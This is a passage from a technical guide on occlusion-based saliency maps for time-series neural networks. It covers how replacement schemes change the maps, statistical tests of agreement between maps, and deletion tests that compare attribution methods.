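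Some of the networks sometimes treated the blurred patch as the target. Blurring an unimportant area could then change the robot's intended movement and make that area appear important. The maps recorded only the size of the change in output, not its direction.

Dai and colleagues averaged many frames from test runs and filled each patch with the matching part of this average image. The false highlights disappeared in the example they show. They compared the maps by eye and gave no agreement figures, so the example shows that the problem exists but not how common it is. The average image is the counterpart of the time-step mean, and both require the same position to mean the same thing in every frame or series.

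### Using the disagreement

Studies of integrated gradients suggest that differences between maps made with different baselines can be informative. *Carefully choose the baseline* (2022) explains a neural network's estimate of global mean temperature for 2022. The Himalayas were very important when the baseline was the climate of 1850–1880, but not when it was zero. Many regions in the deep tropics were important only with the zero baseline. These maps show places rather than time steps, but they also depend on the baseline.

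*Towards Interpretable Damage Detection based on Aerodynamic Pressure Measurements* compares saliency maps made with different baselines. Its networks identify one of six structural conditions from 1.5-second recordings by 37 pressure sensors on a wing section. Maps made with zero and with a baseline that removes each sensor's average level looked alike, and both highlighted sensors 9–17 and 23–29. With each sensor's own mean as the baseline, the highlights were weaker and scattered across isolated time steps. Each sensor's total importance then mostly stayed between −0.5 and 0.5, compared with roughly −2 to 2 for the other baselines.

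The researchers then gave the baselines to the networks as inputs. Accuracy fell to 16.7%, the same as guessing, when the inputs were all zeros or had the sensors' average levels removed. When each sensor was held at its own mean, the networks still identified the condition correctly in 50.4% of recordings at one wing angle and 62.0% at the other. The mean baseline kept much of the evidence that the networks used, which explains why its maps were faint.

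They concluded that the networks relied mainly on differences in level between sensors, and less on changes over time. To check this further, they trained a new network on the sensors' means alone, and it reached average accuracies of 86.5% and 83.7% at the two angles. Networks trained only on the variation around those means reached 47.4% and 34.8%. These results show where the data contain useful information, but the original networks' accuracy on the baselines is more direct evidence of what those networks used.

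## Running an agreement test between replacement schemes

In an agreement test, the analyst makes occlusion maps of the same series with different replacement schemes and measures how closely they match. The test needs little more code than a single map, but the result is harder to judge, because two unrelated smooth maps can correlate at 0.3 by chance, while two maps made with the same noise scheme may correlate at only 0.8.

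### The procedure

1. Fix the model, its output, the preprocessing, the window and the stride. Choose the test series at random, or at random within each class, before looking at any maps.
2. Choose replacement schemes that write different values.
3. Write down the measures of agreement and the decision rule.
4. Map every series with every scheme. For schemes that use random values, make two maps from separate seeds.
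5. Compare the maps of each series, then summarise the comparisons across series.
6. Set the results beside a ceiling and a floor, run the controls and apply the rule.

Zero and the series mean are the same scheme on z-normalised series, so including both inflates the average agreement. If each correlates with matched noise at 0.4, the average over the three pairs is (1 + 0.4 + 0.4)/3 = 0.6 instead of 0.4. Different kinds of local average are nearly as redundant. A reasonable minimum is one constant, one matched noise and one scheme that uses the surrounding signal, such as linear interpolation.

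For the earlier map of 96 windows, the constant and the interpolation need 96 reruns each, and two noise maps with 25 draws per window need 4,800. With the original output, that makes 4,993 runs per series, or about a million for 200 series. If this is too many, it is better to lengthen the stride than to drop the second noise map, which is needed to calculate the ceiling.

The order in step 5 matters because averaging the maps before correlating them hides disagreement. Suppose each map is the sum of a profile common to all series and schemes, with variance 1, and a part specific to that series and scheme, with variance 4. Two maps of the same series then correlate at 1/(1 + 4) = 0.20. Averaging over 100 series first shrinks the specific part's variance to 0.04, so the two average maps correlate at 1/1.04 = 0.96. This high correlation shows that the schemes agree on where importance usually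 lies, even though their maps of any one series agree only weakly.

If a study also needs an average map, ranking the windows within each series before averaging keeps a few series with very large drops from dominating the result. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) does this with image regions for a similar reason.

### Measures of agreement

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) proposed six measures for comparing explanations, based partly on what practitioners said they counted as a disagreement. Three of the measures below come from that set.

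| Measure | Definition | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | Covariance of the two maps divided by the product of their standard deviations | One very large drop can dominate it, and adding a constant to every drop leaves it unchanged |
| Spearman correlation | Pearson correlation of the ranks | The size of the drops, so the order of negligible windows counts as much as the order of important ones |
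| Top-k overlap | Number of windows in the top k of both maps, divided by k | The order within the top k, and near misses |
| Sign agreement | Share of windows whose drops have the same sign in both maps | The size of the drops, so tiny values on either side of zero count as full disagreements |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement among all the maps and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance | Which map differs from the others |

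These measures can give very different results for the same maps, as this invented example shows.

| Window | Drop with series mean | Drop with matched noise | Drop with linear interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.04 | −0.06 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.03 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| 5 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.01 |
| 6 | −0.01 | 0.13 | −0.02 |

The mean and noise maps have a Pearson correlation of 0.85, but it drops to −0.13 without window 1. The Spearman correlation is only 0.20. The maps share one of their top two windows, an overlap of 0.5, and their signs match in two of the six windows.

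*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* counts matching signs only among windows in the top k of both maps, then divides by k. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) uses the same formula. This version ignores tiny drops outside the top k, but it cannot exceed the top-k overlap, so a low value may mean only that the maps selected different windows.

The overlap expected by chance is k divided by the number of windows, or about 0.10 for the top 10 of 96. When windows overlap, two maps often pick neighbouring windows instead of the same one. With a window of 25 steps and a stride of 5, neighbouring windows share 20 steps, so two maps can highlight the same heartbeat and still have different top windows. *Where electrons conduct and where to change it* (2026), a physics paper, compares maps of atoms at single sites and after averaging over small neighbourhoods. For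 a time series, the analyst can average each map over one window length and compare again.

Krippendorff's alpha summarises the agreement among three or more schemes in one number. A value of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means chance agreement and a negative value means systematic disagreement. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019) used alpha to test whether a metric ranks saliency methods in the same order for every image. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) did the same after converting the scores to ranks within each image. In an agreement test, the analyst ranks the windows within each map and calculates one alpha per series.

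In the example, the average squared difference between two maps' ranks for the same window is 3.11, and the value expected by chance is 6.18, so alpha is 1 − 3.11/6.18 = 0.50. But the mean and interpolation maps have a Spearman correlation of 0.94, while the noise map correlates with them at 0.20 and 0.26. Because 0.50 is not close to the correlation for any of the three pairs, the pairwise correlations should be reported with it.

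### Signed or absolute drops

Signed drops suit claims about whether a window supports or opposes the output, while absolute drops suit claims that the output is only sensitive to the window. Absolute drops are also the only option when the output measure has no sign, such as the squared change in a forecast. In the eight-step example, the mean and noise maps had a rank correlation of 1 with signed drops and −0.4 with absolute drops, so the choice can reverse the result.

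A high signed correlation with low sign agreement suggests that one scheme shifts every drop by a similar amount, as the noise did in that example. The difference between the two maps' average drops shows the size of the shift, and analysts should check this difference before comparing absolute drops.

Some two-class models report only the probability of "abnormal", so a positive drop supports the prediction for some patients and opposes it for others. *Validating the Clinical Utility of CineECG 3D Reconstructions through Cross-Modal Feature Attribution* (2026) reverses the signs for patients with a normal diagnosis before comparing maps with expert annotations. In an agreement test, reversing both maps of a series doesn't change the correlations, sign agreement or alpha, but it changes which windows are in the top k. The analyst should therefore align the signs with the predicted class before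 calculating the overlap.

### The ceiling: noise against noise

A noise map contains random error, which limits its correlation with any other map. To measure that error, the analyst makes two noise maps of the same series with the same number of draws but different seeds. If the two maps correlate at 0.80, and each is the true noise map plus independent error, then 80% of the variance in each comes from the true map and 20% from error.

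The mean map has no such error. Its highest possible correlation with one of these noise maps is therefore √0.80, or about 0.89. If the observed correlation between them is 0.60, the estimated correlation without random error is

0.60/√0.80 ≈ 0.67.

The random draws explain only a small part of the disagreement, so most of it comes from the choice of replacement.

This correction is common in neuroscience, where a model's fixed prediction is compared with a noisy recording. *Estimating and interpreting nonlinear receptive field of sensory neural responses* describes a version in which researchers played the same sound six times and correlated the average responses to odd- and even-numbered repetitions. When both maps are noisy, the divisor is the square root of the product of their reliabilities, as in *A task-general connectivity model reveals variation in convergence of cortical inputs*.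 For reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.70, the divisor is √0.56 ≈ 0.75.

The analyst can also average the two noise maps into one, which raises the reliability from r to 2r/(1 + r). *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses* applies this formula to split brain-imaging data. Here the reliability rises from 0.80 to 0.89, and the divisor becomes √0.89 ≈ 0.94. A map made from four times as many draws as one of the original maps would have a reliability of about 0.94.

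Corrected correlations are estimates and can exceed 1. In *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026) found a median corrected correlation of 1.01 between people's responses in one brain region. The correction also becomes unstable when reliability is low. At a reliability of 0.20, it more than doubles both the observed correlation and any error in it, so adding draws is better than correcting.

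The formula applies to Pearson correlations and is only approximate for Spearman. Top-k overlap has no equivalent correction, but the mean map's overlap with each noise map can be compared directly with the overlap between the two noise maps. If the noise maps share only seven of their top ten windows, the analyst can't expect the mean map to match either of them perfectly.

### The floor: smooth maps agree by chance

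Occlusion maps are smooth because their windows overlap. With a window of 25 steps and a stride of 1, neighbouring time steps share 24 of their 25 windows. Averaging would give their saliency values a correlation of about 0.96 even if the drops from different windows were unrelated.

Smooth maps contain fewer independent values than time steps, so high chance correlations are more likely. Afyouni, Smith and Nichols (2019), in *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation*, give an adjustment that dates from 1935:

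effective number of values = N(1 − r₁r₂)/(1 + r₁r₂).

Here N is the number of time steps, and r₁ and r₂ are the correlations between neighbouring steps in each map. For 500 steps and a correlation of 0.95 in both maps, the result is

500 × (1 − 0.9025)/(1 + 0.9025) ≈ 26.

To be significant at the 5% level, a correlation has to exceed about 0.09 in absolute value with 500 independent values, and about 0.39 with 26. A correlation of 0.30 between two such maps would look highly significant in standard software, although it is unremarkable for maps this smooth.

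Afyouni and colleagues show how large this effect is in brain imaging. They correlated the signal from one region of a person's brain with the signals from 114 regions of a different person's brain, so about six should have been significant by chance. They found 40 significant correlations with the uncorrected test and three with their own method, which also accounts for the relationship between the two signals at different time lags.

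The simple formula assumes that the correlation shrinks by a constant factor with each extra step. In a map smoothed only by averaging 25 overlapping windows, the correlation falls in a straight line to zero at 25 steps. For two such maps, the simple formula gives about 20 effective values and a threshold of about 0.44. A more general version, which sums the product of the two maps' autocorrelations over every lag, gives 30 effective values and a threshold of about 0.36. As a rough check, the analyst can compare only windows that don't overlap. A 500-step series has 20 of these, with a threshold of about 0.44 if their drops are independent.

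The observed correlation is the right figure to compare with the floor, because the corrected one is divided by the ceiling, which inflates chance correlations too. In the running example, the observed correlation of 0.60 is well above the floor of 0.39, so the mean and noise maps agree more than smoothness would explain.

Two replacement schemes can pass this test even if their maps agree very little. The threshold applies to one series, and with many series even trivial agreement becomes statistically significant. Chance correlations between maps with 26 effective values have a standard deviation of about 0.2, so the average over 200 independent series has a standard error of 0.014. An average correlation of 0.10 would then be clearly above zero, although the maps would still mostly disagree.

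### Shifting one map against the other

A circular shift estimates the correlation expected by chance without a formula. The analyst shifts one map by a random number of steps, wraps values that run off the end back to the start, and recalculates the correlation. The shifted map keeps its smoothness, but its peaks no longer line up with those of the other map. Repeating this many times gives a range of chance correlations to compare with the observed one.

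Yuan and Shou (2024), in *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series*, point out two problems with circular shifts. Wrapping puts the first and last steps next to each other, which can create a false jump. Neighboring shifts, such as 40 and 41 steps, produce nearly identical maps, so the shifts aren't independent and the share of shifts with a higher correlation than the original isn't a valid p-value.

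Their truncated time-shift test avoids both problems:

1. Remove r steps from each end of one map.
2. Slide a segment of the same length along the other map, from r steps before the correct alignment to r steps after it. This gives 2r + 1 correlations, including the one at the correct alignment.
3. Count how many are at least as high as the correlation at the correct alignment, including that correlation itself. Call this number B.
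4. Calculate u = B/(r + 1). If u is 0.05 or less, the maps are related at the 5% level.

For 500 steps and r = 100, each correlation covers 300 steps, and B can be at most 5 for the test to pass. This limit is strict for smooth maps. If one map's peaks fall three steps later than the other's, the correlation will be highest at a shift of three steps. If the correlation falls evenly on both sides of that shift, seven alignments, including the unshifted one, will match or beat the unshifted correlation, giving u = 7/101 ≈ 0.07. The test then narrowly fails even though the maps highlight almost the same moments.

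The test also requires the sliding map to be stationary, meaning its statistical properties stay the same along its length. Maps of aligned heartbeats usually break this condition because importance tends to concentrate at the same point in every beat.

When there are many series of equal length, it is better to compare maps from different series. The analyst correlates one patient's mean map with another patient's noise map, which preserves the maps' smoothness and any general tendency to highlight certain positions. If maps of the same patient correlate at 0.60 and maps of different patients at 0.50, most of the agreement comes from a profile common to all patients. Yuan and Shou describe this kind of comparison as valid when several independent and identical systems are available.

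To put an interval around the average agreement, the analyst should resample whole patients, because segments from the same patient are not independent. If there is only one long recording, the analyst can instead resample blocks of time, which should be longer than the occlusion window. *Where electrons conduct and where to change it* uses a spatial version of this method, drawing the same blocks from both maps so that neighbouring values stay together.

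### Controls for the model and the signal

Two maps can also agree because of the signal rather than what the model learned. Most replacements change a window with a tall peak more than a nearly flat one, so even an untrained network may respond most strongly when the peak is replaced. The analyst can check for this by repeating the agreement test on copies of the model with random weights. If the mean and noise maps correlate at 0.60 in the trained model and 0.55 in the random copies, their agreement is weak evidence about what the model learned. The raw class score is safer than the probability for this test, because a random network's probabilities may hardly change.

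In *Signal or noise?* (2026), Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues used random weights to test 12 saliency methods for heart recordings. Their data came from 873,710 recordings, each reduced to one representative heartbeat. They trained a separate convolutional network for each of nine diagnoses and repeated the training with ten random seeds, giving 90 models. The models' average score was above 0.95 for every diagnosis, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

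The maps were smoothed, and a Pearson correlation was calculated for each recording. These correlations were then averaged. Spearman correlations gave similar results. Maps from different mathematical families of methods correlated weakly. Among methods that compare the input with a baseline, correlations ranged from 0.34 to 0.96.

They also compared maps made by the same method for models trained with different seeds. The average correlation was between 0.41 and 0.65 for most methods. It was lowest (0.29) for Guided GradCAM, which combines gradients with a network's internal activations, and highest (0.82) for SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input.

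They then randomised the weights of one model, trained to detect atrial fibrillation, layer by layer from the output. Correlations with the original maps fell sharply within the first three steps, and all but three methods ended near zero. SmoothGrad, the most consistent method across seeds, was one of the three exceptions. Its maps were therefore among the least dependent on the learned weights, which suggests that some of its consistency came from the heartbeat itself. Agreement between replacement schemes could have the same cause.

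The study did not include plain occlusion maps or vary the replacement used to make a map, so its correlations do not estimate agreement between schemes. Its comparison across seeds is still worth copying. If changing the replacement alters a map as much as retraining the model does, a claim about what models of this kind rely on is weak, because the map depends on both the replacement and the training run.

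A different control is to retrain the network on the same inputs with shuffled training labels, so that it learns no real connection between signal and class. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Flattened Tokens*, did this for a model that identifies which of four movements a person is imagining from electroencephalography (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity through scalp electrodes. They trained nine models, each tested on a person whose data it had not seen, and recorded signed drops in the probability of the correct class. With shuffled labels, accuracy fell to 26.1%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

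| What Su and colleagues removed | Mean absolute drop, real labels | Mean absolute drop, shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| One electrode | 5.71 percentage points | 0.71 |
| One 2 Hz frequency band | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| One 500 ms patch of time | 0.56 | 0.21 |

The largest single effect also fell, from 22.5 percentage points to at most 2.5. Zeroing an electrode therefore did not produce large drops in every network of this design. The evidence is weaker for patches of time, the closest match to the occlusion maps discussed here, because the drop with shuffled labels was still 38% of the original. The patches also overlapped, and Su and colleagues zeroed one while leaving its neighbours unchanged. At a spacing of 50 ms, most moments appeared in ten patches, so nine copies of the signal remained, which probably kept the effects small.

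Smaller drops don't rule out an artefact of the replacement. A model that has learned nothing may give every class a probability near 25%, which leaves little room for a drop. Su and colleagues also used only zeros, which equalled each channel's mean after normalisation. Repeating the control with a second scheme would show whether the pattern of the map, as well as the size of its values, depends on training.

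Only synthetic data provide a control with a known answer. *xaitimesynth* (2026) is a Python package that generates time series, places the important regions at known positions, and scores maps against them. Its measures include the share of importance inside the correct region and whether the highest point falls there. The analyst should first check that the model uses the planted region, for example by confirming that accuracy falls to chance when the training and test data omit it. The results show which scheme works best for that signal and model, but they may not apply to real recordings.

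### Setting a rule and acting on the result

No established threshold separates agreement from disagreement for occlusion maps. Social scientists often require a Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.8 and draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.8, but that convention was developed for people labelling data. The rule below is one starting point for each pair of schemes. It assumes that the two noise maps correlate at 0.8 or more; if they don't, the analyst should add noise draws first.

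| Result | Condition |
|---|---|
| Agreement | The median corrected correlation is at least 0.8, and the median top-k overlap is no more than 0.1 below that of the two noise maps |
| Disagreement | The median corrected correlation is below 0.4, or the median observed correlation is no higher than in random models or between different series |
| Partial agreement | Anything else |

The corrected correlation of 0.67 would count as partial agreement if the controls gave much lower values. The median can hide a minority of series with completely different maps, so the lowest tenth of the correlations also needs checking. With three or more schemes, the result should be based on the pair that agrees least.

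If the schemes agree, the analyst can publish the map from the scheme that best fits the question and report the agreement beside it. Agreement is evidence that the ranking does not depend on which of the tested schemes was used. It doesn't prove that the ranking is correct, because all the schemes can share an error.

When the schemes agree only partly, the analyst can often still make a smaller claim. They can keep the windows that are in the top k with the same sign under every scheme, and mark the others as dependent on the replacement. In the six-window example, this keeps only window 1 from the top two. Where the schemes disagree may also suggest a cause, such as a signal already close to the mean or a jump at a window's edge.

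When two replacement schemes disagree, the analyst should run checks before interpreting the difference. For conflicting methods in general, Sarpong and Commey propose first confirming that both explain the same output at the same level of detail, then comparing their baselines, and then measuring each method's approximation error against a run with a larger budget. Replacement schemes have different baselines by design, so instead of comparing them, the analyst should check that the values outside the window are identical in both inputs, then repeat the noise map with many more draws.

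If the disagreement remains, each map applies to a different question. Sarpong and Commey argue that dependence on the baseline is a failure only when researchers leave the baseline unstated or present the result as the single correct one. An analyst with a specific question can therefore still use the map that fits it. For example, the map made with zero replacement fits the question "what if the appliance had been off?" The analyst should choose a map based on the question or on tests with synthetic data, not because it looks most plausible. Without a reason to prefer one scheme, the analyst should show all the maps and not name any one window as the most important.

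### What to report

Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item checklist for attribution studies in July 2026. They offer it as a suggestion, not an agreed standard. Applied to an agreement test, it covers the following:

| Checklist item | What to state |
|---|---|
| 1. Model and output | Architecture, training data, and the class probability, raw score or forecast measure |
| 2. Features and display | Window length, stride, treatment of channels, and any smoothing or removal of signs |
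| 3. Baseline | Every replacement scheme, its units and the data behind any average |
| 4. Perturbation distribution | The properties that the noise matches, or the values that an infilling method receives |
| 5. Sampling design | Whether windows are overwritten one at a time, and how overlapping drops are combined |
| 6. Mathematical properties | That drops need not add up to the total change in output, and that an unused time step can score above zero if it shares a window with a used one |
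| 7. Approximation and randomness | Draws per window, seeds, standard errors and the correlation between the two noise maps |
| 8. Sanity checks | Results with random weights or shuffled labels |
| 9. Faithfulness and stability | Any deletion test, with its own replacement scheme, and the agreement between maps |
| 10. Known failure modes | Windows close to a replacement value, jumps at the edges and out-of-distribution inputs |

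The report of an agreement test also needs to state how many series the analyst tested and how the analyst chose them, the spread of correlations across series as well as the median, how the floor was set, and the decision rule with the date it was fixed. Publishing the individual maps as data would let readers apply a different rule.

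## Testing a finished map by deletion, where the replacement matters again

Maps made with different replacement schemes can agree and still be wrong about the model. A deletion test checks a map against the model directly by overwriting time steps in order of their mapped importance. It usually tracks the probability of the class the model originally predicted. If the map is accurate, that probability should fall quickly when the test starts with the highest-ranked steps. Researchers use the test to compare occlusion with gradients and other techniques, but it also needs replacement values, and changing them can reverse the techniques' ranking.

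### Two orders and the degradation score

The analyst runs the test once starting with the most important steps and once starting with the least important. Each run produces a curve of the model's output as the deletions accumulate. The degradation score is the average gap between the curves:

DS = (1/m) Σ (Lᵢ − Mᵢ), summed over i = 1 to m.

Here m is the number of deletions, Mᵢ is the output after i deletions when the most important steps are deleted first, and Lᵢ is the same output when the least important are deleted first. If the outputs are probabilities, the score lies between −1 and 1. A score of zero means the order made no difference, and a negative score means the map has the order backwards. Researchers often stop after overwriting half the series, because the two runs together have then covered every step once.

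Many studies report only the curve for deleting the most important steps first. These invented results show why that can mislead. The original probability is 0.90, and each of the five deletions overwrites another 10% of the series.

| Case | Output, most important first | Output, least important first | Average of first curve | DS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate map, suitable replacement | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 | 0.90, 0.88, 0.85, 0.80, 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
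| Accurate map, ruinous replacement | 0.05, 0.02, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.06, 0.02, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Random map | 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50, 0.40 | 0.82, 0.69, 0.61, 0.49, 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.004 |
| Reversed map | 0.90, 0.88, 0.85, 0.80, 0.72 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 | 0.83 | −0.58 |

A replacement that destroys the prediction wherever it is inserted makes the first curve fall fast regardless of how good the map is, so it gives the best result if the analyst looks only at that curve. Šimić and colleagues show a real case in which the probability fell from 1 to 0 within two deletions in either order. With a milder replacement, the same map of the same series produced well-separated curves.

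The random map's two curves are almost the same, but the first falls steadily and looks plausible on its own. The reversed map looks useless from its first curve, although inverting its ranking would make it accurate.

### An index of consistency and magnitude

A map can score well on average even if it works very well on some series and fails on the rest. Šimić and colleagues therefore combine two quantities in their consistency-magnitude index.

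The magnitude, D, is a degradation score that gives early deletions more weight. The gap at step i of n counts by ((n − i + 1)/n)³, so a gap halfway through counts about one-eighth as much as one at the start. They divide the total by its largest possible value. The consistency, P, is the share of series with a positive D minus the share with a negative D. The index is the harmonic mean of the two sizes:

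CMI = 2|D||P| / (|D| + |P|), or 0 if D and P have opposite signs.

The index is low if either D or P is low, even when the other is high. For example, D = 0.30 and P = 0.90 give an index of 0.45. If a replacement barely alters the input, D might be only 0.01, and with the same P the index falls to 0.02.

Because the index uses absolute values, a map that consistently reverses the order scores the same as one that consistently gets the order right. The analyst still has to check the signs.

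### Twenty-three replacements compared

Šimić and colleagues used this index in the largest comparison of replacements for deletion tests on time series. The five datasets came from the UCR archive: two of engine noise (FordA and FordB), two of fetal heart recordings, and Wafer, a set of sensor readings from chip manufacturing in which one class is rare. They trained five kinds of network on each:

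- ResNet and Inception, both convolutional networks
- an LSTM
- a multilayer perceptron, which connects every input to every unit in its first layer
- a vision transformer adapted to time series

The study trained 30 models for each combination of dataset and architecture and kept the five with the best test scores. It tested 12 attribution methods, including one that assigned importance at random, with 23 replacements. It ranked regions, each 2.5% or 10% of the series' length, by average importance and overwrote them in turn until 50% of the series had been replaced.

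The paper scored each replacement by the highest index that any attribution method reached with it. Zero, the series mean and a Laplace filter had the best overall averages, and the paper recommends them as defaults.

Zero and the series mean are the same replacement on these normalised series, and the Laplace filter gives nearly the same values when the signal is smooth. It replaces each value with xₜ₋₁ − 2xₜ + xₜ₊₁, which is close to zero wherever the signal is smooth. For example, it turns a sine wave that repeats every 40 steps into an inverted wave with 2.5% of the original height. Testing a smooth signal with all three replacements therefore adds little to testing it with one. On the first heart dataset, zero scored 0.716 and the Laplace filter 0.714 with Inception, and both scored 0.77 with the vision transformer. They differed more on Wafer with ResNet, where zero scored 0.40 and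 the Laplace filter 0.46.

In particular settings, other replacements often scored higher. The table gives some of the winners.

| Dataset | Network | Region size | Best replacement | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FordA | ResNet | 2.5% | Linear interpolation | 0.45 |
| FordB | ResNet | 2.5% | Window mean | 0.53 |
| Wafer | ResNet | 2.5% | Laplace filter | 0.46 |
| Fetal heart 1 | ResNet | 2.5% | Copy of the preceding stretch | 0.81 |
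| Fetal heart 1 | LSTM | 2.5% | Copy of values from both sides | 0.77 |
| Fetal heart 1 | Multilayer perceptron | 2.5% | Half signal, half uniform noise | 0.83 |
| Fetal heart 1 | Inception | 2.5% | Zero or series mean | 0.72 |
| Fetal heart 1 | Inception | 10% | Cubic interpolation | 0.62 |

Some of these wins are narrow. On FordA, linear interpolation scored 0.453 and carrying the last value forward scored 0.435, with a standard deviation of about 0.02 across the five trained models. On Wafer, the winner's standard deviation was 0.16, much larger than its lead. Choosing among the better replacements often matters less than avoiding a bad one. Two deliberately absurd replacements, with values 100 times larger than any in the series, scored zero on FordA with ResNet.

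But the same absurd values did well with multilayer perceptrons and on the Wafer dataset. Šimić and colleagues suspect that the perceptrons had learned a spurious pattern that strong replacements exploited, but they did not test this. The two smoothing filters did no better than the absurd values on average, because they remove noise but leave the signal's main shape in place.

ResNet and Inception reached similar accuracy on the first heart dataset, but different replacements suited them. The right replacement therefore depends on what the model learned as well as on the data. A generator trained only to imitate the data could produce realistic values that are still poorly suited to testing a particular model.

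### Region size and attribution methods

Larger regions generally lowered the index. With the best replacement for each dataset, it fell by about 0.32 on FordA, 0.22 on FordB and 0.04 to 0.06 on the others. Šimić and colleagues suggest that a large region includes many irrelevant steps. Large regions also make the test coarser, since 10% regions allow five deletions before half the series is deleted, compared with 20 for 2.5% regions.

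The size of the region also changed which replacements worked. Copying a neighbouring stretch was among the best choices for small regions on FordA but lost 0.32 with large ones. Cubic interpolation, which fits a curve through nearby values, gained 0.25 and 0.21 on the two heart datasets when the regions grew, possibly because it restores less of a long gap than of a short one.

The ranking of the attribution methods was more stable. Feature ablation, which is occlusion with a window of one time step, was the best on average. Its average rank was between 1.1 and 1.3 for four of the architectures and 3.0 for the multilayer perceptron. GradCAM, which builds a coarse map from a convolutional network's internal activations, did almost as well on the two networks that support it, where it ranked first with large regions. KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by sampling, and LIME performed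 poorly throughout.

Other methods varied much more. DeepLIFT, which traces differences from a baseline back through the network, had an average rank of 1.8 for ResNet and 8.1 out of 10 for the vision transformer. In a demonstration on wrist-sensor recordings of seizures, walking, running and sawing, multiplying the input by its gradient ranked first, ahead of even feature ablation.

As a sanity check, Šimić and colleagues also ran the test on an untrained ResNet, where no replacement scored above 0.006. This is reassuring, but the check is easy to pass, because an untrained network's probabilities may hardly change no matter what the analyst overwrites.

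### Combining several replacements

If the best map depends on which replacement is used, the analyst needs a way to combine the results. Šimić and colleagues illustrate their method with four attribution methods and two replacements.

| Attribution method | Index with uniform noise | Rank | Index with series mean | Rank | Weighted average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.0450 | 2 | 0.4506 | 1 | 1.01 |
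| Guided GradCAM | 0.0412 | 3 | 0.4247 | 2 | 2.01 |
| Feature ablation | 0.0491 | 1 | 0.3099 | 3 | 2.98 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.0251 | 4 | 0.1605 | 4 | 4.00 |

Feature ablation wins with uniform noise, and integrated gradients wins with the mean. The weight of each replacement is the square of the highest index in its column, which is 0.0024 for noise and 0.203 for the mean. For integrated gradients, the weighted average rank is

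(2 × 0.0024 + 1 × 0.203)/(0.0024 + 0.203) ≈ 1.01.

The mean gets about 84 times as much weight as the noise, so the combined ranking is the same as the mean's. With equal weights, integrated gradients would still rank first, but feature ablation would move up to second.

Weighting limits the effect of a replacement that barely separates good maps from bad ones, but the weights depend on the maps being tested. A replacement that happens to suit one attribution method produces a high top score, so it gets more weight in deciding whether that method wins. Redundant replacements, such as zero and the mean on normalised data, also distort the result.

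### Earlier evidence that the winner changes

In 2023, Schlegel and Keim compared 16 replacements and seven attribution methods on three UCR datasets. They replaced the time steps whose importance exceeded a threshold, gradually lowered the threshold, and counted how many series changed predicted class. They replaced steps only in order from most to least important.

When Schlegel and Keim replaced single time steps with zeros on FordA, occlusion changed the most predictions, 2,029 of 3,601. When they replaced whole stretches with extremely low values, plain gradients changed the most, with 2,088 against 1,639 for occlusion. On the similar FordB dataset, occlusion came last with single-step zeros. They concluded that one replacement is not enough to choose an attribution method and recommended combining the results of several.

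With single-step zeros on FordA, the other six methods each changed between 1,743 and 1,746 predictions, or about 48.4% of the series, close to the smaller class's 48.7% share of the training set. On FordB, the usual count was 1,777 of 3,636, or 48.9%, and the smaller class makes up 48.8%. One would expect these figures if overwriting enough of any series made the model assign it to the same class, because series already in that class could not change, however good the map. Schlegel and Keim suspected something similar on FordB, where their model seemed to recognise a narrow pattern for one class and put everything else in the other.

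### When the replacement resembles one class

To examine this problem, Baer and colleagues trained ResNet and InceptionTime on four UCR datasets and drew 300 test series from each class. They tested five attribution methods with six named replacements and a range of constants, overwriting the steps in 2% increments up to 50%.

The results for InceptionTime on Wafer show how far the ranking can move.

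| Attribution method | DS with zero | DS with Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.278 | −0.204 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.079 | −0.098 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.050 | 0.177 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.044 | 0.119 |
| Plain gradients | 0.024 | 0.016 |

Occlusion drops from first to last, although the maps, series and model are the same. GradientSHAP, which averages gradients at random points between the input and a baseline, rises from third to first. The rank correlation between the columns is −0.6.

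To see whether a score applies to every class, Baer and colleagues subtract a penalty for differences between classes. With two classes, the penalty is half the absolute difference between their average scores:

DS_c = DS − ½|DS₁ − DS₀|.

When the classes are the same size, DS is (DS₁ + DS₀)/2, so the penalised score is the lower of the two class averages. Both averages can therefore be calculated from the published figures, and the table gives them for InceptionTime's occlusion maps.

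| Dataset and replacement | Overall DS | Lower class average | Higher class average |
|---|---|---|---|
| FordA, zero | 0.205 | −0.001 | 0.411 |
| Wafer, zero | 0.278 | 0.016 | 0.540 |
| Wafer, Gaussian noise | −0.204 | −0.419 | 0.011 |

In each row, one class scores almost zero and the other accounts for nearly the whole result. The overall score of 0.205 on FordA therefore describes neither class well.

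A replacement that resembles one class can lower the deletion scores of maps for that class. Suppose a classifier labels calm engine signals "healthy" and signals with a burst of vibration "faulty". A run of zeros looks like a calm signal. In a faulty series, writing zeros over the burst sharply lowers the probability of "faulty", while writing them elsewhere makes little difference, so a map that highlights the burst scores high. In a healthy series, zeros leave the signal calm wherever they go, so the probability of "healthy" barely changes and the score is near zero even for a perfect map.

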